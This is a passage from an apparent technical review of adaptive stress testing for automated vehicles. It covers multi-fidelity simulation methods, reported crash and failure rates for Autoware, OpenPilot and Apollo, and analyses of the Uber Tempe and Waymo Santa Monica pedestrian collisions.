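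In one test on DriveSim, NVIDIA's high-fidelity simulator, each step took about 9 seconds. At that speed, the 800,000 steps that Koren and colleagues used in 2018 to train a neural policy for a single starting layout would take 82 days. The general network that covered a range of starting conditions needed at least 5 million steps, which would take about 1.4 years. A company can run many copies of a simulator at once, but it still pays for all the computing, and it may have to repeat the search for every software release.

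Leaving the sensors out of the search is one way to save time. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* connected AST to the CARLA simulator and searched without rendering anything, which let the simulation run at ten times real-time speed. Sensor data were generated afterwards, only for the trajectories the search had visited. The next planned step was to use these data to fit a better model of the sensor errors and then search again. In the one published example, a car hits a cyclist because of errors in the cyclist's measured position and velocity. The perception software does not run during the search, so the solver cannot look for scenes that cause it to make errors.

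In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) kept the computationally intensive simulator in the search but tried to run it for fewer steps.

### Working backwards from a crash in a cheap simulator

Their method looks for a crash in a cheap simulator and then adapts it to the expensive one. Replaying the same disturbances is often not enough. In the crossing test, a car at full speed passes through the collision zone in about 0.45 seconds, so a small difference in timing between the simulators can turn a hit into a miss. The method therefore uses the cheap crash as a demonstration for the backward algorithm:

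1. Run AST in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure, and store the sequence of disturbances.
2. In the expensive simulator, apply the stored disturbances up to a point shortly before the crash.
3. From there, let a neural policy choose the disturbances, and train it on many short runs.
4. Move the starting point back along the demonstration and continue training the same policy.
5. Repeat until the policy can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

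To see why this is efficient, suppose a crash requires the right disturbance at each of ten steps, and a random disturbance is right one time in five. A random run from the beginning then crashes about once in 10 million tries (5¹⁰). A random run from the last step crashes one time in five, so the policy soon learns what to do there. Moving the start back one step adds only one new choice, and a random guess is again right one time in five.

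Starting near the crash also shortens the runs, at least if the simulator can save its state instead of replaying the earlier part of the demonstration each time.

The backward algorithm comes from research on teaching programs to play games. In its original form, the starting point moves back only when the policy scores at least as well as the demonstration. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer used the algorithm within a single simulator and trained for a small, fixed number of rounds at each starting point, so that they knew the total amount of training in advance.

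The stopping rule matters more with two simulators, because a crash in the low-fidelity simulator may be impossible in the high-fidelity one. The original algorithm would then stay at its first starting point forever. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer keep moving the starting point back even when training finds no failure, and reject the candidate crash after five consecutive moves without a failure. The tester can then try a different crash from the low-fidelity simulator.

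An earlier start gives the solver more time to correct a near miss. If a pedestrian's acceleration cannot exceed 1 m/s², the solver can shift the pedestrian by only 5 mm in 0.1 seconds, but by 50 cm in one second. The number of moves allowed before rejection is therefore a trade-off. If training begins at the last step and each move covers 0.1 seconds, five moves go back half a second, enough to shift the pedestrian by about 12 cm. The rule may then reject some crashes that an earlier start could have recovered.

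### Four pairs of simulators

To test the method, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer built four pairs of simulators for the crossing scenario. In each pair, the low-fidelity version simplified one thing. In the last pair, for example, only the high-fidelity version used a simulated LiDAR and an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into squares and estimates which of them contain something. The researchers compared the backward algorithm with an ordinary AST search run directly in the high-fidelity version, counting the steps each took in that version before the first failure.

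| Simplification in the cheap version | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Expensive steps, direct search | Backward algorithm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 19,760 | 44,800 | 44% |
| Rounded dynamics | 13,320 | 46,800 | 28% |
| No tracker | 18,600 | 44,800 | 42% |
| No LiDAR or occupancy grid | 6,330 | 135,000 | 5% |

These figures leave out the work in the cheap simulator. In the time-step case, the cheap search took another 25,600 steps, so the method used 45,360 steps in total, slightly more than the direct search. Whether it saves anything depends on c, the cost of a cheap step as a fraction of an expensive one. The method is cheaper if

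$$19{,}760 + 25{,}600\,c < 44{,}800, \quad\text{or}\quad c < 0.98.$$

If a low-fidelity step takes a tenth as much computation as a high-fidelity one, the total is equivalent to 22,320 high-fidelity steps, half the computation that direct search requires.

For this pair, though, c is probably close to 1. A simulator with longer time steps does much the same calculation at each step, so it saves time only by taking fewer steps, and the count of 25,600 already includes that saving. The method may therefore have saved no computing at all in the time-step case. The LiDAR case is much more convincing, because the method avoided almost 129,000 high-fidelity steps, each of which included the LiDAR processing that the low-fidelity version left out.

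The difference in speed between real simulators can also be smaller than one might expect. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and high-fidelity simulators running the same driving software and found that a test in the simple simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times faster. At those two ratios, the method's total running time in the time-step case would be 76% and 58% of direct search's, respectively, a useful saving but much less than one would infer from the step counts.

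Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also did not repeat the runs. Both searches are random, so the number of steps before the first failure can vary widely between runs. Chance alone could explain a twofold difference, though probably not the 20-fold difference in the LiDAR case. The direct search took exactly 44,800 steps in two of the four cases, so the same run may have been used for both. The number of steps to a first failure also does not measure how likely that failure is.

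### Reusing the cheap simulator's policy

The standard version of the method takes only the sequence of disturbances from the low-fidelity simulator and trains a new neural network in the high-fidelity one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also tried starting with the network they had trained in the low-fidelity simulator. Some of these runs failed to find a collision, even though starting with a network that already produces roughly the right disturbances should help.

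A likely reason is that a trained policy explores too little, because training narrows the range of disturbances it tries. Suppose the standard deviation of an acceleration has shrunk to 0.1 m/s², and the high-fidelity simulator requires an acceleration 0.4 m/s² above the policy's mean. The policy draws a value that high only about once in 30,000 steps. A new network with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² would draw a value that far above its own mean about one time in three.

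Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, found the same problem when the car changes but the simulator does not. One of their tests used an IDM car with a blind spot that shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions, as if its makers were gradually improving it. The simplest approach, continuing to train the solver from the previous version, often produced a worse solver than training from scratch.

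The paper reports better results from leaving the old solvers unchanged, training a new one alongside them, and combining them all with learned weights, as in the five-car left-turn test. For cars with quite different faults, it also adds a learned transformation to each old solver's inputs and outputs. For example, if one car is blind on the left and another on the right, a solution for the first might work on the second if mirrored. The same approach could presumably adapt a solver from a simple simulator to a high-fidelity one, although the paper did not test this.

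### A collision in NVIDIA DriveSim

The four pairs are all variations on a simple crossing simulator, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also tried the method on DriveSim, where it found a failure after 4,060 steps. This took 10 hours, or 8.9 seconds per step.

They did not run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison. Such a search would have taken about 110 hours, or four and a half days, if it had needed 44,800 steps, as in the time-step and tracker cases, and two weeks if it had needed 135,000, as in the LiDAR case. Both estimates assume that a direct search in DriveSim is about as hard as one in the simple simulators and that the time per step stays the same. Neither assumption is certain, but the method probably saved days of computing.

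The modified IDM still drove the car in this test. The collision therefore came from a car-following formula with known faults, and it is not evidence about NVIDIA's driving software or anyone else's. The test did show that AST can control an industrial simulator and find a failure there in less than a day. Koren's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, presents AST as a way to validate automated vehicles at scale in high-fidelity simulators, but a single collision with a simple driver model is only a first step toward that.

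### Failures that only one simulator produces

Some crashes in a low-fidelity simulator are spurious failures, caused by the simulator's inaccuracy rather than by the car. For example, a simulator that rounds positions to the nearest 10 cm can turn a miss of a few centimetres into a hit. The backward algorithm handles these failures fairly well because it accepts a crash only after reproducing it in the high-fidelity simulator. Spurious failures still take up computing time but do not end up in the results.

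Failures that occur only in the high-fidelity simulator are harder to find. The search begins with a crash from the simple simulator, so it is biased toward failures that both simulators can produce. In the LiDAR tests by Delecki and colleagues, for example, 15 missing laser points reversed a vehicle's estimated heading. That error cannot occur in a simulator that gives the car the true positions of other vehicles. Training in the high-fidelity simulator might still find such a failure, but only if it lies close to the demonstration.

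Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer reply that they want to find instructive failures, not to estimate the probability of failure. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that their sample is biased, since an engineer can learn from a crash without knowing how representative it is. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the method misses some failures. The failures that only a detailed simulator can produce are the main reason to use one, and they are probably among the most instructive. A tester could reduce the problem by using some of the available computing time to search directly in the detailed simulator.

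Sorokin and colleagues ran two open-source driving systems through 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator to measure how often the simulators disagree. They tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving stack, in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplies the true positions of obstacles. They tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, in BeamNG, which has detailed vehicle physics, and in a two-dimensional simulator. The verdicts from the two simulators matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

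Nearly all of this agreement came from scenarios in which nothing went wrong. Only 6.5% of the cheap simulator's failures also occurred in the detailed one for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% for FrenetiX. In the other direction, the cheap simulators reproduced 11.3% and 25.4% of the detailed simulators' failures. These percentages are rough, because only about ten scenarios failed in both simulators. (The paper's text also describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, while its percentages imply the opposite, so some of the figures may be the wrong way round. On either reading, about three-quarters or more of the failures in each simulator did not occur in the other.)

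If only 6.5% of the failures found in a low-fidelity simulator also occur in the high-fidelity one, a tester who replays them would have to try about 15 to confirm one. The backward algorithm should do better because it can change the disturbances, but with simulators this different it would probably have to reject many candidates. Each pair of simulators that Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer used differed in only one respect, which makes the task easier than with most real simulators.

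### Letting the search choose the simulator

The backward algorithm finishes using the simple simulator before it starts using the high-fidelity one, while later methods switch between simulators during the search. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. This version also chooses which simulator to run, weighing what a test would add against the computation it requires. It found failures about as well as a search that used only the high-fidelity simulator, with much less computation.

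In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. They describe the work by Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer as the only earlier study of safety validation with several levels of fidelity, and note that it passes information only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. Their own solver also sends information back, using what it learns in the high-fidelity simulator to correct its model of the low-fidelity one. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, moves to the high-fidelity simulator once it has enough data, and returns to the low-fidelity one when it reaches unfamiliar states.

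They tested this on a four-by-four grid, where the solver tries to intercept another agent. Some squares contain puddles, where a move succeeds only 20% of the time, and the simple simulator ignores the puddles. Early in the search, the two-simulator solver found up to six times as many failures per sample as a solver with only the accurate simulator. The advantage disappeared once both converged. The method needs a finite list of states and actions, so it could not handle the crossing test without major changes.

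*SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, is a recent method for testing complete driving software. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far. For each new scenario, a classifier estimates the probability that the fast and detailed simulators would produce the same pass-or-fail result. The scenario runs in the fast simulator if that probability is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. The researchers then check every reported failure in the detailed simulator. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures over six searches, with the same time limit for each method.

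| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | *SimFusion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Some of these failures are not collisions. In the pedestrian scenario, passing within a metre of the pedestrian while moving counted as a failure, and FrenetiX could also fail by ending up more than 2 m from its goal. Unlike AST, *SimFusion* has no likelihood model.

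Most of the gain in the table seems to come from mixing the two simulators rather than from using the classifier to choose between them. *SimFusion* found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario. For FrenetiX, the random version must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

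Training the classifier also takes a long time. The paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, while a single search took at most 3. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Training would not be worthwhile for one search, and the researchers would have to check whether the classifier still worked after a major change to the car's software. The classifier also misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% with FrenetiX.

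Another approach is to run several detailed simulators and keep only the failures on which they agree. Sorokin and colleagues note that this filters out spurious failures but multiplies the computation required. They also describe MFBO-Drive (2026), which uses Bayesian optimisation to choose both the scenario and the simulator's level of detail, for example by lowering its frame rate.

### Learning which details matter

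A detailed simulator often has dozens of settings, and a tester may not know which of them affect the car. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) used the search to identify them. They used a commercial 3D simulator from Applied Intuition with 16 settings, including the frame rate, shadows, camera noise and the number of times a laser pulse can bounce. The 13 settings with a fixed list of values alone allow 128,000 combinations.

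The car in this study follows a preset path. A neural network finds vehicles and people in the camera image, and the LiDAR measures where they are. The car brakes if it predicts that it will pass within one car length of an obstacle. The scenarios come from reports of real crashes involving automated vehicles.

During training, every scenario runs twice, once at full detail and once with the simplified settings being tested. The settings succeed if both runs produce the same test result and the simplified run is fast enough. For example, if turning shadows off succeeds 30 times and fails 10 times, its estimated success rate is 75%. The search tries promising values more often but keeps testing uncertain ones. It also learns which versions of each scenario tend to make the car fail.

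After training, the average time to find a failure was up to 18 times shorter than with random scenarios at full detail. This speedup came from both faster simulation and a better choice of scenarios. The learned settings also made learning up to twice as fast in two new types of scenario.

The method treats every setting as independent of the others, but some settings interact. For example, one setting controls the strength of bloom, the glow around bright lights, but it has no effect when another setting turns bloom off. A more serious risk is that two shortcuts could be harmless separately but together hide a pedestrian from the camera. The search would detect the disagreement between the two runs, but it would lower the estimates for both shortcuts without attributing the disagreement to their combination.

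### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer gave up on estimating the probability of failure, but a search that combines low-fidelity and high-fidelity tests can both find failures and estimate their probability. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues developed such a method at Waymo in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They used 44,911 short scenes from real driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. They scored the danger of each scene from the shortest time to collision in each continuation, and counted the most dangerous 1% as near-accidents.

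The full test uses all 32 continuations of a scene, and the smaller test uses a random five, which takes 5/32 of the computation. A Gaussian process predicts each scene's score from the scores of similar scenes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method picks the tests that should most reduce the uncertainty about the near-accident rate per unit of computation. This stage uses only as much computation as 50 full tests.

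It then draws about 2,250 scenes for the resource-intensive test, favouring those the model predicts will be dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this skew, so the estimated rate is right on average even if the model is poor, although a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

This second stage found 51% of all the near-accidents, compared with 5% for the same number of scenes chosen at random, and the variance of the estimated rate was about 16 times smaller. Most of the improvement came from choosing scenes well, since a version that used only compute-intensive tests in the first stage still found 39%.

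The quick test runs in the same simulator as the full test, but with fewer repetitions. Its results are noisier, but they contain no errors from simplified physics or missing sensors. The method chooses among recorded scenes and does not control the disturbances within them, so it cannot build up a rare failure step by step as AST does. A tester could use it to find the most dangerous scenes and then run AST from each of them.

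## Complete driving systems, test tracks and real crashes

No published study appears to have run adaptive stress testing (AST) with a likelihood model on a complete driving stack, from raw sensor data to the brakes. In DriveSim, a car-following formula controlled the car. The LiDAR tests in simulated rain used real detection, tracking and prediction software but had no planner. Warner and colleagues applied AST to a commercial truck planner, one module of a stack. Companies may have run fuller tests without publishing them.

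Whole-system tests are uncommon with other methods too. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a survey of research on rare and difficult driving situations, found them in 9% of studies. Complete driving systems are slow to simulate and may behave differently from run to run, which would make AST's replays unreliable. A tester may therefore have to modify the driving software before starting a search.

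### Language models as planners

In the most recent AST study of driving decisions, Chakraborty and colleagues tested language models as planners on a simulated highway. They froze the traffic at one moment and asked the model five times whether to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The solver then altered the prompt, for example by removing the other cars' speeds, and queried the model again.

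They scored each version of the prompt by a measure of undesirability, U. In most tests U was higher the more the five answers disagreed, and in others it was higher when the chosen actions led to worse driving. The solver's reward for each alteration was the change in U. Over K alterations, these changes add up to the final value:

$$(U_1 - 0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_K - U_{K-1}) = U_K$$

The solver is therefore not penalized for using more disturbances. If removing three of the four sensor readings confuses the model slightly more than removing one, the solver removes three, even though three sensors rarely fail together. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures. Without one, the solver searches for the most confusing prompt rather than the most likely failure.

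The full searches covered three small open models. Llama 3.2 gave at least three different answers to each of about 60% of the prompt settings tried, compared with 52% for Dolphin 3.0 and 24% for Qwen 3. In one dangerous scene, Llama was about as likely to speed up as to slow down. Searching only a quarter of the possible settings gave similar percentages and would save a good deal of money with a commercial model.

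When the researchers used the worst prompts during complete drives, some made Qwen crash, but not consistently. All three models are far weaker than current ones, and they received a written description of the traffic instead of sensor data.

### Crash rates for OpenPilot and Autoware

The closest work to AST on complete systems also uses a likelihood model, but to estimate how often the system fails. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that Comma AI sells for ordinary cars. OpenPilot uses a neural network for perception and a planner based on model predictive control. They ran it in the CARLA simulator, in highway traffic modelled on recorded human driving.

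Adaptive multilevel splitting produced an estimate of one failure per 1,250 miles with about a hundredth of the simulations that random sampling would need. The earlier *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) found only 2 to 20 times as many rare events as random sampling.

OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then, so at that rate it would have failed about 8,000 times on the road. Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents, which may be because a human driver supervises OpenPilot and can correct its mistakes. A failure also need not be a crash, because their method counts any run in which a safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision, falls below a chosen threshold.

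Norden and colleagues objected that searching for the most likely failure requires a white-box model of the system. AST does not need one if the simulation is repeatable. OpenPilot was not repeatable at first, because its modules run independently in real time. Norden and colleagues built a modified version that keeps the modules synchronised with the simulator, and AST could also use such a version.

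In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by testing Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on 14 driving tasks in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They wanted difficult cases that a car could still handle. For vehicles cutting in, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible test case and left out any that needed harder braking than human drivers had used in 11,701 examples from recorded traffic.

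This is a cautious way to exclude unfair tests, since drivers seldom brake as hard as their cars allow. Even so, Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 tasks. Each case ran three times, and a single collision was enough to fail a task. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Test cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
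| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |

(The paper calls the last column a percentage of cases, but the figures give whole numbers only if each of the three runs counts separately.)

The two pedestrian results matter most for AST. Autoware hit nobody in 150 runs at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs elsewhere. It may rely on the marked crosswalk to decide when to yield. The crossing test by Koren and colleagues uses a marked crosswalk, so testing only that layout could miss this fault, however good the search.

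Liu and colleagues then put Autoware into continuous traffic. The other drivers follow a model of normal behaviour but make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers would, and importance sampling corrects for the difference. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which the simulated human drivers matched closely. Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not perform as well as a commercial system such as Waymo's, so this rate does not apply to robotaxis.

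The search also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for, which made Autoware stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

Their evidence from the track is more limited. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes tests at Mcity in which a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles that the researchers added to its view of the track. The car had several kinds of crash with these vehicles, as it had in simulation, but the study does not report how often the track and simulation results agreed. In one case the car had the right of way but could have avoided the collision by acting earlier. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on two tasks at the track, one with a vehicle and one with a pedestrian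 or similar road user, and it passed both.

### Rerunning simulated failures on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did measure the agreement. They tested Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 release of Baidu's open-source driving stack, so its faults are weak evidence about Apollo today. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

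Each test specifies when the pedestrian starts walking, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause. Fremont and colleagues drew these three values uniformly from fixed ranges, without modelling how likely each value is in reality, and ran 1,294 tests in a detailed simulation of the track. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of tests. They then chose seven tests to run on the real track.

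| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track tests confirmed 62.5% of the unsafe simulation results and 93.3% of the safe ones. The first figure comes from only eight runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. But simulation was clearly useful for choosing what to test. If the team had picked eight of the simulated tests at random, there would have been an 85% chance that none were unsafe even in simulation. Avoiding wasted track tests matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

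The simulated distances were much less reliable than the verdicts. In one test, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. Two other tests looked more dangerous in simulation, with minimum distances of 4.05 and 4.78 m, yet all seven of their track runs were safe. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

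When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same test of Apollo five times with identical settings, the car took a slightly different path each time. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences arose inside Apollo or in its connection to the simulator. An AST solver that replayed its disturbances on this system might not return to the same state.

By replaying the recorded data, the researchers traced the six unsafe track runs to three probable faults:

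- **Missed pedestrian (one run):** Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and hit it. This was the only collision.
- **Indecisive planner (four runs):** The planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.
- **Wrong prediction (one run):** Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car, so it treated moving forward as safe.

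In all six runs, a pedestrian paused in the road, behaviour to which the original AST likelihood model assigns an extremely low likelihood. A solver using that model would therefore tend to avoid the behaviour that exposed Apollo's faults.

### Current stacks and valid failures

Fremont and colleagues used LGSVL, a simulator that is no longer maintained, so their experiment is hard to repeat with newer software. Most current work uses CARLA. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) connects CARLA to 12 driving systems and five search methods, but so far only example failures have been published. One system, which uses a vision-language model, stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another test, three cars running the same software blocked one another at a junction, a fault that a test with one automated car could not reveal.

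*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts with a simulated drive in which nothing went wrong and finds the moments when another road user came closest to the car's likely path. It restarts the simulation a few seconds before each of these moments, changes the nearest vehicle's type or steering, and checks for a collision. Like the backward algorithm, Foresee begins its search close to a possible failure, but it has no likelihood model.

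Foresee took 6.4 hours to find about 94 collisions involving InterFuser, a neural driving system that uses cameras and LiDAR. An exhaustive search, which restarted from every second of every drive, found 233 but took 66.5 hours.

Foresee also found 30 failures in Apollo 8, a later release than the one tested on the track. In 21 of them the car hit an object such as a wall, a pole or a bench. The usual cause was a vehicle moving into Apollo's lane. The planner produced a sharp path to avoid it, the controller overcorrected, and the car swung from side to side until it left the lane. It then hit objects that its perception software did not reliably detect.

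It is harder to tell which of these failures the car could reasonably be expected to avoid. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as small, and consider them realistic because the simulator accepts them. But Foresee draws the other vehicle's steering at random from CARLA's entire range, from full left to full right, so some of the failures may begin with a swerve that no driver would make. The growing oscillation is still a fault in Apollo, but an engineer would want to know whether an ordinary lane change can also cause it.

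Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule in *Dynasto*, although they tested simple learned controllers in highway-env, not full driving stacks. Another vehicle is trained to cause a collision, and the failure is valid only if that vehicle left a safe distance when it cut in or braked. Temporal logic rules check this automatically and also reject collisions in which the other vehicle accelerates into the back of the tested car. After the training, a second search varies the starting positions and speeds, which raised the number of valid failures by 60 to 70%. The researchers then grouped about 200 failures for each controller into roughly 12 patterns that a person could inspect.

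As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the result depends on the response time, which Humeniuk and colleagues assume is 0.2 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, their formula gives a safe distance of 25 × 0.2 + 5, or 10 m, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds. Many drivers would call a cut-in at that distance reckless. With a response time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 m, and some of the failures counted as valid would become invalid.

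A full-stack test needs both the safe-distance rule and the confirmation in a detailed simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used. The rule removes failures caused by unreasonable behaviour by other road users, and the confirmation removes those caused by a crude simulator.

### Two pedestrian crashes

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, to watch the road, but it also described several faults in the software.

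The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 27 m. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

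The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

The original crossing test could not have found the classification fault, because its car doesn't have to work out which objects are pedestrians and its tracker never loses their history. A crossing test on Uber's full software might have found the fault with hardly any search, as long as it included a person with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. The one-second wait would have been even easier to find, because it delays the car's response to any sudden emergency.

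In the Waymo collision in Santa Monica, a tall SUV had hidden the child. The original crossing test has no parked vehicles, so nothing blocks the car's view. The solver could imitate a hidden pedestrian with measurement errors, but keeping the measured position 1 m from the true one for a second would lower the later version of the score by about 32 points. That is a large penalty for a blocked view, which is ordinary beside a row of parked cars. If the simulator included the SUV, hiding the child would carry no penalty.

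The table lists what a crossing test would need to expose each fault from the track and the two crashes.

| Fault | What the test would need |
|---|---|
| Apollo misses a pedestrian for a second | Real detection software and simulated sensor data |
| Apollo alternates between yielding and overtaking | The real planner and a pedestrian who may hesitate |
| Apollo expects the pedestrian to walk around the car | The real prediction module and a pedestrian who may hesitate |
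| Uber's software stops using an object's history | The real classifier and tracker, and a person pushing a bicycle |
| Uber's software does not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks | A crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Uber's car waits a second before emergency braking | The real planner and a sudden hazard |
| Waymo's car may have approached too fast | A parked vehicle that blocks the view, and a reference driver who can choose a lower speed |

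The last entry is a fault only if a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

### What industry uses

Carmakers publish little about their testing methods. *From Research to Practice* is the best recent account. For it, 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker assessed 17 research papers. The practitioners already use subset simulation. None of the papers used AST, but one used a method similar to the crossing test. It trained a simulated pedestrian, using reinforcement learning, to get hit by the car. The practitioners thought this could add useful scenarios, but they don't use it.

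One obstacle is that many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its engineers cannot yet freely search or alter with their tools. A crossing test cannot run on a fixed recording. The company is moving toward simulations in which other road users respond to the car. The practitioners were particularly interested in a method that trains several vehicles together to create dangerous situations.

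They were more sceptical of searches that reward any broken rule, because these may produce implausible scenarios. They preferred a method that uses braking distances and vehicle dynamics to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle, since systems differ most clearly near that limit. They also confirmed that a pedestrian's clothing can make perception software miss part or all of the person, for instance when its colour blends into the background. None of the AST crossing tests varies clothing, and a simulator that supplies only positions could not show the effect of clothing.

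These are the views of one company, and the practitioners judged the papers from summaries without trying the methods. Their use of subset simulation, which also needs a probability distribution over scenarios, suggests that the company already has some of what AST's likelihood model requires. To adopt AST, it would have to extend that distribution to what road users and sensors do at every step, and connect it to a simulator that can repeat a run exactly.
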